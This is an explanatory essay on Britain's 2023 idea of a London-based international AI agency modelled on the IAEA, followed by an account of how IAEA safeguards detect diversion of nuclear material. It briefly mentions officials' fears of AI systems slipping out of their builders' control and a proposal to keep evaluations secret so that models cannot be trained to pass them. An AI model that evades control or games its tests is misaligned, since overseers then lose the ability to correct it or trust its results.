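# Britain's 2023 idea of a London-based international AI agency modelled on the IAEA

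## Background: why a nuclear-style agency for AI was being discussed in spring 2023

In early June 2023 British newspapers reported that Downing Street was considering a global authority for artificial intelligence (AI), based in London and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The authority was never created. By November the government had set up a national testing organisation called the AI Safety Institute. Twenty-eight countries meeting at Bletchley Park had also agreed to commission a scientific report on the state of the technology.

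Most proposals that year borrowed from an existing international body, and the two relevant here are the IAEA and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IAEA, founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, promotes civil nuclear energy and uses declarations, measurements and inspections to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The IPCC assesses published climate science for governments and has no regulatory power. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would have needed the right to enter sites that companies and states prefer to keep closed, while one modelled on the IPCC would mainly have needed scientists and governments willing to read their assessments.

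### Frontier AI and the alarm of spring 2023

The AI systems that worried people in 2023 were the few most capable ones, which British officials came to call frontier AI. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the Bletchley meeting, defines them as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the abilities of "today's most advanced models". The government's discussion paper for the same meeting gave examples, chiefly the large language models underlying ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. The word "today's" makes the definition ambiguous. If officials update the comparison each year, models drop off the list as better ones appear, but if they fix it at 2023, the list only grows. This ambiguity hardly matters for a summit agenda, but it matters a good deal for an inspectorate, which has to know whom it may inspect.

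Officials were mainly worried about misuse and loss of control. Misuse could mean a model helping someone mount a biological or cyber attack. Loss of control meant that advanced systems might not act in line with the values and intentions of the people who built them. Officials left bias, misinformation and the automation of jobs to existing international processes and each country's own rules.

The discussion started with GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in March 2023, a few months after its chatbot ChatGPT had made language models familiar to the public. More than 1,000 researchers and technologists, including Elon Musk, responded with an open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google to speak more freely about the danger. These warnings were about the direction and speed of AI development, and did not depend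 on GPT-4 itself being catastrophic. Even in November, a summary of a Bletchley discussion that the UK government (2023) published as chair described GPT-4 and its equivalents as making attacks only "slightly easier" for less sophisticated people.

In May 2023 President Biden's administration brought the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google to Washington, and the White House listed the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, among those present. On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, appeared before a Senate subcommittee. He proposed licensing and testing requirements for models before release, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*, and said that although the United States should go first, "to be effective we do need something global". The Christian Science Monitor, in *ChatGPT CEO to Congress*, reported that Altman cited the United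 Nations' nuclear agency as a precedent, and that Gary Marcus, another witness who wanted an AI regulator, also hoped for an international one. Altman conceded that the idea might sound naive, but he thought it workable because building such models takes scarce specialised chips, and the United States has power over the companies that supply and use them.

### What OpenAI asked for

Six days later, on 22 May, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever put the idea in writing in a short OpenAI blog post, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). Much of the later debate in London and elsewhere goes back to one paragraph of it. The three used "superintelligence" to mean future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work). They thought it conceivable that within ten years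 AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations of the day.

OpenAI's May 2023 post "Governance of superintelligence" offered three ideas. The first was that the leading developers should coordinate, either by joining a project set up by major governments or by agreeing to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. The second was that the world was "likely to eventually need something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". The third was that researchers should work out how to make a superintelligence safe, which nobody yet knew how to do.

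In the founders' rough design, any project above a certain level of capability, or of resources such as computing power, would come under an international authority. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and place restrictions on the extent of deployment and the level of security. Tracking computing power and energy use would help it find these projects, and the founders said this gave them some hope that the scheme could work. They proposed that companies first adopt parts of the future rules voluntarily and that individual countries then put them into effect. The agency would deal only with existential risk, meaning human extinction or something close to it, and leave each country to decide questions such as what an AI may say.

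Of these powers, inspecting and auditing are ways to gather information. Testing for compliance requires safety standards for superintelligence, which did not exist in 2023. Restricting deployment goes further, since the agency would have to overrule a company and perhaps the government behind it. The post does not specify the threshold figure, who would belong to the agency, where it would be based, or what would happen if a country refused to admit inspectors. Quartz said at the time that it was unclear which models would fall below the threshold.

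The nuclear comparison was also awkward in a way that OpenAI's founders did not discuss. The IAEA's inspectors look for material on its way to a weapon, whereas OpenAI's agency would have overseen the building of the technology whose risks it was meant to control. The founders wanted superintelligence built. They argued that stopping it would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail, because the cost of building superintelligence falls every year and the number of builders rises. The agency they had in mind was therefore closer in some ways to an aviation regulator than to a non-proliferation body.

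They also did not intend it for the products then on sale. They considered the risks of existing systems comparable to those of other internet technologies, and wanted companies and open-source projects to remain free of licences and audits below "a significant capability threshold". On that reading, GPT-4 would have been exempt. The text can be read either as sensible targeting or as a company asking for strict rules that would not apply to its current business. Altman himself later became less enthusiastic about oversight. Fortune (2025) reported that in May 2025 he asked the Senate for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", whereas two years earlier he had urged it to create a licensing agency.

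According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), OpenAI's founders proposed an IAEA-style agency for AI in 2023. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea, and others followed with rival models, including the IPCC and the International Civil Aviation Organization.

### Britain's position, and a question in the Commons

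When Britain entered this debate, its AI policy was only eight weeks old and did not include a new international agency. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), the white paper the UK government published on 29 March, set out five principles for the use of AI: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a right to contest decisions and seek redress. Existing regulators were to apply them, each in its own field, and ministers ruled out a new AI regulator. Ministers did not intend to legislate at first, for fear of burdening businesses too early, though they expected in time to oblige regulators to have regard to the principles. They presented this approach as a freedom gained by leaving the European Union, whose own AI Act was then in draft, and cited DeepMind, the London laboratory owned by Google, as one example of British strength. Abroad, the government planned to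 work through existing organisations, such as the OECD, the G7, the Council of Europe, UNESCO, the standards bodies and the Global Partnership on AI, a forum of 29 countries.

On the evening of 22 May, the day of OpenAI's post, the opposition Labour MP Darren Jones suggested in the House of Commons that Britain might house such an agency. Jones, who chaired the Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee, had been pressing ministers on AI for some weeks. Early in May he had asked them how they would protect elections from it, as LBC reported in *MPs raise concerns about AI 'explosion'* (2023). He made the suggestion in the last debate of the sitting, *National AI Strategy and UNESCO AI Ethics Framework* (2023), a slot in which a single MP raises a subject and a minister answers.

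Most of his speech was about other things. He sorted the uses of AI by risk, from booking a restaurant to helping a terrorist build a bomb, and asked what the government had done about the UNESCO ethics framework it had signed in 2021. He agreed that regulation should favour innovation, but said a policy without new legislation was incomplete because most existing regulators lacked the capacity and expertise to carry it out. At the end of April he had written to ministers asking them to convene other countries, primarily Canada, the United States and, as far as possible, China, on the safe testing of the most advanced AI. He welcomed the process on generative AI that the G7 had just started at Hiroshima, but doubted that existing forums could build the shared physical or digital facilities such testing would need, or monitor activity inside start-ups and multinational companies.

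Near the end, he mentioned that OpenAI had that day called for an intergovernmental organisation to oversee high-risk AI. "Would it not be great if that organisation was based in Britain?" he asked. He did not say what powers, funding or members it would have. His April letter, which emphasised testing and involving China, was closer to what the government would do by November.

Paul Scully, the junior minister for science, innovation and technology, replied for the government. He listed its spending on AI, including more than £2.5 billion since 2014, £900 million for a supercomputer and research computing, and £100 million to start a Foundation Model Taskforce. He then said Britain was active in the Council of Europe, the Global Partnership on AI, UNESCO, the OECD, the G7 and the standards organisations. It had also opened a technology dialogue with the United States in January and signed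 an accord with Japan four days earlier. This list was nearly the same as the one in the white paper. Scully did not address the question of hosting. He was slightly more open on domestic law, urging Jones to "exercise caution" before concluding that the government saw no need for legislation, but said that for the moment it was building on existing regulation.

On 22 May the government's public position did not include a new agency, and a minister who had a clear opportunity to endorse one did not do so. But a minister's reply to a late debate, given from a prepared text, is weak evidence of what Downing Street was thinking.

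### Downing Street and the extinction statement

Two days later the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, another American developer of frontier models. Their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), records that they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Officials had already named existential risk from artificial general intelligence in the March white paper, as an example of a high-impact, low-probability risk that a central risk unit should monitor, but it appeared only in a box deep inside that consultation document. By May the prime minister was discussing existential risk with the people building the systems.

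The meeting produced few firm commitments. The four men discussed safety measures, voluntary steps that the companies were considering, and "possible avenues" for international collaboration on safety and regulation. Sunak described Britain as well placed to lead the international discussion. The executives agreed to work with the Taskforce, which would develop approaches to AI safety that could inform international ones. The published statement does not mention an agency, but it links a British technical body with Britain's claim to lead abroad, which the white paper had kept separate.

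On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released the 22-word statement that did most to link AI with nuclear weapons in the public mind. Its signatories held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and his fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio among them, along with all three executives Sunak had just met and professors from Chinese universities. Meta's leaders had not signed.

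The Center for AI Safety's statement compared the risk from AI to that of nuclear war but did not propose an institution to manage it. Even if AI were as grave a threat as nuclear war, an agency could control it by the same means only if inspectors had something to count, weigh or seal. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, came closer to the idea of international control. He compared the moment with the conversations among nuclear scientists before the atomic bomb, and pointed out that the world had since cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war. A government looking for a model would naturally have thought of the IAEA next.

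Sunak shared the statement online the same day and told broadcasters he wanted people "to be reassured that the government is looking very carefully at this", as STV News reported in *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. He said Britain could play a "leadership role" by working with companies and other countries. He had raised AI at the G7 summit in Japan and would raise it again with Biden in Washington the following week. By 7 June, the day before that meeting, he was more guarded. According to LBC's *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics* (2023), he appeared to acknowledge the comparison but said he wished to avoid "scaremongering".

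It was less clear whether other governments saw Britain as a leader. American and EU officials did not include Britain when they met in Sweden in May to discuss rules for AI, and critics took this as a sign that it had lost influence by leaving the EU. Sunak denied that British influence was waning. He cited his meeting with the three executives and argued that Britain was stronger in AI than any other democracy except the United States, based on its number of companies, investment and quality of research. Bloomberg reported in *Sunak to Pitch Leading AI Role for UK* (2023) that he arrived in Washington hoping to establish a global watchdog in London.

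## What was reported in June 2023, and what ministers said on the record

The Times had reported the idea of a London watchdog on 3 June, four days before Bloomberg. According to The Week, an Indian magazine that relayed the story, a global AI authority in London modelled on the IAEA was "among the ideas under consideration" in Downing Street, and Sunak would discuss cooperation on monitoring AI when he saw Biden the following week. Plans were at an early stage, but the government might recruit quickly to get the authority running if Sunak pressed ahead. NDTV's *Rishi Sunak Considers Global AI Watchdog To Oversee Threats* quotes an unnamed minister who told the newspaper that Britain would be "the best place" in the world for any new body. The minister's reason was that many leading AI companies already had a strong presence in the country.

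Nobody in that account committed the government to anything. The minister was discussing where a new body should be based if one were created. A government source added that Sunak was "very alive to the need for international alignment on the approach to AI", but a prime minister can pursue alignment without founding an organisation.

Anonymous briefing of this kind is routine in British politics. A prime minister's staff can use it to test an idea on voters and foreign governments, then drop the idea without retracting anything. People inside government can also use it to push for a plan their colleagues have not agreed to. A briefed story is therefore decent evidence that somebody senior liked an idea, but not that the government had chosen it.

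Three days earlier, officials had told another newspaper nearly the opposite. The Guardian's *UK should play leading role on global AI guidelines* (2023), published on 31 May, reported government sources as saying that creating a new international organisation was not a realistic option. They wanted Britain to help coordinate the separate efforts of European, Asian and American regulators, and they thought other countries would prefer Britain's principles to the EU's bans on particular products. The article also mentions Altman's call for an IAEA equivalent and Darren Jones's suggestion that Britain host it, so the sources were probably rejecting this idea. Either the two newspapers had spoken to different people, or Downing Street had become more favourable to the idea within three days.

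### A regulator, a laboratory and a summit

The Financial Times then reported a larger version of the plan. Information Age's *Rishi Sunak lobbying for launch of UK-hosted global AI regulator*, which summarised the story, said the government was drawing on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, as well as the IAEA. Governments fund CERN jointly because its accelerators cost more than any one of them wants to spend, and scientists go there to do research, whereas the IAEA checks on work done elsewhere. A "CERN for AI" would have needed a great deal of computing power and researchers to use it, but no right to enter anybody else's premises.

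Sajid Javid, a former Conservative chancellor, wanted both a research body and a regulator. He thought a body like CERN would provide a "very controlled environment" for developing AI, and said "you need a regulator and also ethical research backed by western governments". Western backing makes more sense for a shared laboratory, which can choose its members, than for an inspectorate, which would have had no way of checking on China if it were confined to friendly countries.

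An unnamed ally of Sunak told the Financial Times that the first step was "agreeing a joint approach and ensuring international alignment". The Times's government source had also used the phrase "international alignment", which suggests an agreed press line. If the same few people briefed both newspapers, the second story is weaker confirmation of the first than a story from independent sources would be.

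Javid also made his case under his own name. Writing in the Sunday Times on 4 June, Javid (2023) began with President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, which had led to the creation of the IAEA, and called for "an IAEA-esque framework of principles, responsibilities and communication". He set it three goals:

- AI developers should answer for what they build, by evaluating the risks of their models, sharing data openly and spending more on safety.
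- An ethical framework should make the use of AI safe and transparent, with AI-generated content marked as such.
- A global fund, which he wanted Britain's aid budget to support, should steer investment towards humanitarian aims.

The article does not propose inspectors, a headquarters or a duty on states to admit them. Javid doubted that a comprehensive system was achievable at the speed AI was moving, and he wanted Britain to get the United States, China and the EU to the negotiating table. By the first weekend in June, people were already using the IAEA's name for both a London-based authority and a set of principles with no staff.

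Fox News (2023), relaying a report by Politico, said that Sunak also planned to suggest a summit in London where "like-minded" allies would discuss the risks of AI and how to regulate it. Politico's sources were two Whitehall officials and a government adviser, and the idea had reportedly come up at Sunak's meeting with the three AI executives in May. Sunak also reportedly hoped that Biden would support Britain leading an IAEA equivalent. Reporters had heard about all three ideas, an agency, a laboratory and a summit, from unnamed sources before Sunak left for Washington.

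### The Washington visit

The government announced only the summit. In *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), issued on 7 June, it promised an autumn meeting where countries, companies and researchers would agree measures to "evaluate and monitor the most significant risks from AI". It did not specify who would do the monitoring, which is the sort of work an agency does. Sunak would also urge allies and companies to develop an "international framework" for the safe development and use of AI. The government linked the summit to talks already under way at the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, and said the foreign secretary would convene the UN Security Council's first briefing on AI in July.

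In endorsements released with the announcement, Hassabis and Amodei welcomed the effort to bring countries together, and Hugh Milward of Microsoft praised "the kind of multi-lateral agreement the Prime Minister is proposing", though an agreement would fall short of an agency. Altman, whose company had asked for an agency two weeks earlier, did not contribute a comment.

Sunak again defended Britain's standing in AI, telling reporters on the plane that "this midsized country happens to be a global leader", according to Michigan Public's *In his 1st White House visit, Rishi Sunak talks Ukraine, AI* (2023). Mujtaba Rahman of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, saw "something of a scramble" by Sunak to find an important role in a fast-moving debate, and expected him to struggle. Downing Street described the summit as a chance for like-minded countries to come together, but Sunak's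 official spokesman said no when asked whether this meant an alliance against China and Russia (Hughes, *Sunak announces UK will host AI summit ahead of talks with Biden*, 2023).

Before the two leaders' talks on 8 June, Biden told Sunak that AI would play a big part in the greatest economic transformation since the Industrial Revolution and that he wanted to hear Sunak's views on it (White House, *Remarks by President Biden and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak*, 2023). Nobody mentions an AI agency, a watchdog or the IAEA in the full transcript of their joint press conference after the talks, *The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak* (2023). Sunak said at the conference that he and Biden had agreed "to work together on AI safety, including multilaterally", and that he looked forward to hosting the summit.

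Laura Barrón-López of the PBS NewsHour asked Sunak how regulating AI would go any differently from the global effort on climate change, which she called another existential threat. Sunak could have named a new institution in his answer, but he spoke instead of "guardrails" that he and Biden wanted to discuss with other countries, and of measures that governments could carry out together. He cited COP, the annual UN climate conference, as an example of countries working together, and said AI needed the same spirit of urgency.

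Biden came a little closer. He said "We're looking to Great Britain to lead that effort this fall", and described the effort as "putting together a proposal", then corrected this to, or perhaps just added, "a group of nations". The timing suggests he meant the summit. He was endorsing Britain as the convener of a discussion, though a generous reader could take "a group of nations" as the start of something permanent. He did not say what the group would do, except work out how to deal with AI.

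The Financial Times and The Times, the two newspapers that had reported the proposed agency, each had one chance to ask questions. The Financial Times asked about Ukraine. The Times asked about globalisation, American industrial policy and whether Nato should have a British secretary general. Neither correspondent thought the agency worth his one chance, though with a war on, that hardly proves the idea had been abandoned.

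The main product of the visit was the Atlantic Declaration, which Sunak presented as a new kind of economic partnership. He said the two countries would start negotiations on critical minerals, make it easier to move data between them, work towards recognising more of each other's professional qualifications, and do joint research on quantum technology, semiconductors and AI. The joint research faintly resembles the CERN idea, but neither leader made the comparison or announced a shared laboratory.

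Several commentators nevertheless wrote as if Sunak had formally proposed the agency. The Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden*, a note from a Washington think tank, described a three-part "grand plan" for a summit, an IAEA-style watchdog and a research body. It placed the research body under CERN's auspices, whereas the Financial Times story had used CERN only as a model. UnHerd (2023), a British opinion site, said on 9 June that the prime minister's office was seeking to found the watchdog and needed Biden's blessing for it. The Spectator's *Don't stifle AI* (2023) went furthest, stating that Sunak had "proposed a research centre and regulatory body" in his meeting with Biden. He may have done so in private, but The Spectator gave no source, and its claim is hard to reconcile with what either man said in public that day. The idea had been "under consideration" on 3 June, and no minister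 publicly proposed it in the week that followed.

### "Geographical home"

Four days after the press conference, Sunak opened London Tech Week, an industry conference. In his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), he said he wanted Britain to be "not just the intellectual home but the geographical home, of global AI safety regulation". This is as close as any minister came in public to the reported plan, because "geographical home" suggests an institution with an office in Britain.

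The rest of the speech does not support that. Sunak offered three things: safety research in Britain through the Taskforce, cooperation between countries and laboratories, and the use of AI in public services. The "home" line belongs to the second and comes straight after he announced the summit and compared it with COP, which moves to a different city every year. He named no body and did not hint at a treaty or legal powers over companies. The one new practical commitment was that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. An inspectorate would want such access, but the companies were granting it voluntarily and to one government.

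Journalists who had seen the line in advance read more into it. Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023) reported early that morning that Sunak was positioning Britain "as a potential home of a global regulator", but this was the reporter's interpretation. The same article quotes Sunak more vaguely telling broadcasters in America that Britain was well placed to lead in developing a "global architecture for regulation". That could include a regulator, or it could mean compatible national rules and a regular meeting. The speech fits either reading, which may have appealed to a government that had not made up its mind.

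### Sentinel, the version with a design

The fullest design came from outside government. On 13 June, the day after the speech, the former Labour prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague published a joint report on AI. *A New National Purpose* (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, 2023) proposed a national laboratory, provisionally named Sentinel, to test advanced AI systems and learn how to control them. The laboratory would loosely resemble CERN and aim to become the "brain" of an international regulator that worked much like the IAEA.

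They argued that research had to come first because nobody yet knew how to regulate these systems. Developers kept discovering new abilities in models they had already built, and no theory predicted what the next model would be able to do. Rules written without constant testing would soon be wrong. Sentinel would therefore work out which evaluations to use and invent new ones, keeping some secret so that developers could not train dangerous models to pass them. It would also advise member countries on whether superintelligent abilities were likely within two years, and could help coordinate a slowdown.

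Under the plan, Britain would start the laboratory at once, partly with money taken from the AI work of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. Allied countries could then join without paying a premium, and Britain would promise not to use membership as leverage in other negotiations, as the paper said the EU had done with its Horizon research programme. Within five years Sentinel would "form the international regulatory function" for AI. The design is slightly unclear here, because one sentence describes Sentinel as the research arm of a separate regulator and the next seems to make it the regulator itself. The paper gives much less detail about the regulator than about the laboratory.

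Companies might begin by pledging to hand over the code and other details of their models, and the law could require it if enough countries agreed. Membership could become compulsory for AI companies above a certain size, and companies might have to put their most capable models through Sentinel's evaluations before supplying them to the governments of member countries. Separately, the authors wanted developers to report any training run that used more than a set amount of compute, such as the amount used for GPT-4. Of the measures proposed in Britain that month, this was probably the closest to the declarations that nuclear inspectors rely on.

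Macon-Cooney and colleagues gave no budget for Sentinel, but said it would be better not to fund the laboratory at all than to fund it too little to matter globally. They pointed to DeepMind, which had spent about £1 billion a year before its merger with Google's other AI team. That was about ten times the Taskforce's entire starting fund.

They also kept China out of the main design, Sentinel, which was for allies. With China they wanted a loose global agreement on principles, without legal enforcement at first, and a UN framework or treaty limited to the most urgent dangers. This made their version more realistic than a universal inspectorate but less like the IAEA, whose members include countries that distrust one another.

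The Independent's *UK should set up 'national lab' to become world leader in AI* mentioned Sunak's Tech Week speech alongside the report. The report shows that serious people close to both main parties were thinking along these lines, but neither it nor the timing of the speech shows that ministers had adopted its proposals. The report urged the government to go much further than it had.

### A question in the Lords

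On 26 June, Lord Harries of Pentregarth, a former bishop who sat with no party, asked a minister directly about the IAEA in the House of Lords. According to Hansard (2023), the official record of Parliament, he first asked what the government was doing to reach a global agreement on regulating advanced AI. Viscount Camrose, a junior minister in the science and technology department, cited the coming summit, the white paper and the G7. Lord Harries then asked whether China had responded to Sunak's initiatives, and whether the minister agreed that the IAEA was "one possible role model" for monitoring future developments.

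Camrose answered the part about China. He said China ranked second in the world in AI, so the government did not envisage excluding it from talks on frontier risks, though it would take account of the dangers of involving China. He said nothing about the IAEA. Ministers who get two questions at once often answer the easier one, but China was not an easy subject in 2023, and he could have briefly welcomed the IAEA comparison if it had been government policy. Nobody in the chamber asked him about it again.

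Later in the exchange Camrose spoke of the need for "a single interoperable regulatory and safety regime", a bigger ambition than anything in the white paper. But interoperable rules are rules that different countries write to fit together, so the phrase suggests coordination between national regulators, which is what the Guardian's sources had described in May.

### How far it was ever policy

The evidence that people in Downing Street discussed the agency is fairly good. The Times, the Financial Times and Bloomberg all reported it within five days, a minister spoke to one of them about where a new body should be based, and Javid, who knew the government well, was arguing for something similar in print. Bloomberg gave no source for Sunak's hopes for a London watchdog, and the other two reports may share a source, but it would be odd if all three had made it up.

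The evidence that the agency became government policy is very weak. Ministers did not propose it publicly in June, although they had at least four good opportunities, at the summit announcement, the Washington press conference, the Tech Week speech and the Lords question. The best counterargument is that a government would not announce such a plan before securing American support, so Sunak might have asked Biden in private first. That is possible, and it would make the agency a serious diplomatic aim for a few days, but not a policy, since the government never told Parliament, the public or, as far as the record shows, its other allies that it wanted one. Most likely, the agency was one of several ways to give Britain a leading role, some people around Sunak liked it while others thought it unrealistic, and the summit was the option everybody could accept.

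The lack of detail in the design supports the same conclusion. The press reports specify only a city, a model and the general purpose of overseeing threats from AI. OpenAI's post had listed powers of inspection and audit, but no British minister adopted that list. The table compares the London agency with Sentinel on the questions that any founding treaty or statute would have had to settle.

| Design choice | The London agency, in press reports and ministers' statements | Sentinel |
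|---|---|---|
| Members | Not specified | Britain first, then allied countries; possibly compulsory for large AI companies |
| Legal basis | Not specified | British legislation at first; "international legislation" later, with no draft |
| Powers | "Oversee" and "monitor", with no legal powers named | Testing models; access to code, by pledge or by law |
| Object of inspection | Not specified | The most capable current models |
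| Budget | Not specified | No figure; DeepMind's £1 billion a year as a benchmark |
| Sanctions | Not specified | None against states; companies that skipped evaluations might be unable to supply member governments |

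## How the IAEA detects and reports violations

The IAEA's Statute has set rules on membership, inspection and penalties since the 1950s. The text, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), begins by instructing the agency to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity".

A member planning a civil nuclear project can ask the IAEA for fissionable material, equipment or help finding finance. In return, it must promise not to use any of this for military purposes, and give inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" relevant to that promise. If it breaks these terms, the agency can stop the help and take the material back.

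In 1957 these terms covered only the agency's own projects and whatever else a state chose to submit, until the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 extended them. A country without nuclear weapons that joins the treaty gives up the right to acquire them and accepts inspection of all its peaceful nuclear material, but keeps what the treaty calls an "inalienable right" to civil nuclear energy.

The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 do not have to accept inspection. Each has volunteered some civil sites, and the agency chooses which of them to inspect. According to the IAEA's Safeguards Glossary, they volunteered partly because other countries feared inspection would put their own nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. The five can also withdraw material from inspection. In 2024 the agency found that material at the selected sites had stayed in peaceful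 use "or had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements", as quoted by Nuclear Engineering International. Britain is one of the five, so it had never had to accept full inspection itself when it considered hosting an AI agency modelled on the IAEA.

### How long it took, and what it costs

Eisenhower gave his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953. Governments approved the IAEA's Statute in October 1956. It required ratification by 18 states, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, and took effect in July 1957.

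The agency's first inspection rules, in 1961, applied only to reactors with a thermal output below 100 megawatts. The Board of Governors, which runs the agency between annual conferences, extended them to larger reactors in 1964, to reprocessing plants in 1966 and to fuel factories in 1968. After the NPT came into force in March 1970, the Board approved a model agreement in April 1971 for inspecting a country's entire civil programme. States have signed agreements based on it since 1972.

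Comprehensive inspection therefore began about nineteen years after the speech. Much of the delay came from waiting for a treaty that obliged states to accept inspectors, rather than from working out how to inspect, so a later agency might move faster if governments were willing. The Times reported that London might recruit quickly to get its authority running, but hiring staff is easier than getting states to accept inspectors.

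The agency is fairly cheap. The United States paid roughly $200 million a year, or 25 per cent of its funding, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2021), which implies a total of around $800 million. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, a little over two per site. The rules also cap routine inspections. A reactor can receive at most 50 person-days of inspection a year, and a site with very little nuclear material only one inspection. For plants that handle plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, the cap is at least 450 person-days a year.

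### Declarations, accounts and inspections

The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) sets out the terms on which a state lets inspectors in. The state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, so that the agency can check that none of it is diverted to weapons. The agency's definition of diversion also includes removal "for purposes unknown". Inspectors therefore need to find only that material is missing and the state cannot explain where it went, even if they have no evidence of a bomb or a plan for one.

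Within 30 days of the end of the month in which its agreement takes effect, the state must send the agency a list of all the material covered. It must also describe the design of each facility. Before 1992, it could submit the design of a new plant as late as 180 days before nuclear material arrived there. The Board changed the rule that year, and states now have to provide early design information as soon as they decide to build.

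The state also runs a national accounting system, which divides its plants into "material balance areas", zones small and well defined enough for the operator to measure all the material that enters, leaves or stays inside. Operators record each change, and the state reports the changes to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month. From time to time, the operator counts and measures all the material on hand. The IAEA audits the state's accounts, much as an outside auditor checks a company's.

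Inspectors compare the reports with the plant's own records, then weigh, sample and measure material for themselves. They cannot measure every container in a large store, so they take a random sample, using this formula for its size:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of containers, β is the chance of missing a diversion that the agency will accept, and D is the smallest number of containers somebody would have to empty to get enough material for a weapon. In an invented store of 100 containers, each holding 2 kg of plutonium, a thief must empty at least four to remove 8 kg. If the agency wants a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of those four, β is 0.1 and the formula gives 43.8, so inspectors check 44 containers. The agency also uses lower chances of detection, 50 and 20 per cent, where it can accept more risk.

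Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals and cameras. A seal shows whether anybody has opened a container, and some camera systems send their data straight to its headquarters in Vienna. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with clean cotton cloths. Laboratories can then analyse single particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across, which may reveal what material people handled in a room long after it has gone.

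The state keeps some control over inspections. It can object to any individual inspector and send officials to accompany those it accepts, as long as they don't cause delay. Inspectors may not operate any part of the plant or give orders to its staff. On routine inspections they have access only to "strategic points" agreed in advance. They normally give 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium and a week's notice elsewhere, although they can make some visits without warning. The agency must also protect any commercial secrets it learns. States and companies probably would not have signed without these limits, but the limits also made it easier for a determined state to cheat, as Iraq later did.

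### How much is too much, and how soon

The model agreement's goal is "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of material, and the agency has set figures for both. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material with which the agency cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. Timeliness depends on how long it would take to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon.

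| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | As above | 1–3 weeks |
| Either, in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20 per cent uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

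The times assume that the cheating state has already built and tested everything else, including the conversion plant and the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. They determine how often inspectors need to look. A yearly check might catch the diversion of low-enriched fuel before it became a weapon, but would be useless for plutonium metal.

The IAEA's "significant quantity" is a planning value for inspections, and it allows for material lost in manufacture. People often describe it as the least material needed for a bomb, which *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, calls incorrect. Some critics think the figure is far too high. An analysis published by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center repeats an earlier argument by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the agency should cut the values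 for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, which would bring plutonium down to roughly 1 kg. The agency has kept its figures. If the critics are right, a country could take enough material for a weapon while staying below the quantity that inspectors plan around. Lowering that quantity would require much more precise measurement.

### Material unaccounted for

Some nuclear material comes in separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, which inspectors can count. If one is missing, something is wrong. Reprocessing plants and fuel factories handle powders and liquids, some of which stick to pipes or leave in waste, and no instrument weighs them perfectly. In these plants the books almost never balance exactly. The agency calls the gap material unaccounted for, or MUF:

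MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg, ships 790 kg and finishes with 127 kg. Its MUF is 120 + 800 − 790 − 127 = 3 kg. Suppose also that the combined error in these measurements has a standard deviation of 2 kg.

The agency asks whether measurement error alone could explain the gap. It usually treats a result as statistically significant only if it lies more than two or three standard deviations from zero, which here means more than 4 or 6 kg. Even if nothing had gone missing, a plant like this would show a shortage of 3 kg or more about one time in fifteen, so an inspectorate that accused governments on that evidence would soon make false accusations. But material could still be missing. Three standard deviations on either side of the result run from −3 kg to 9 kg, so the true loss could be zero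 or more than a significant quantity.

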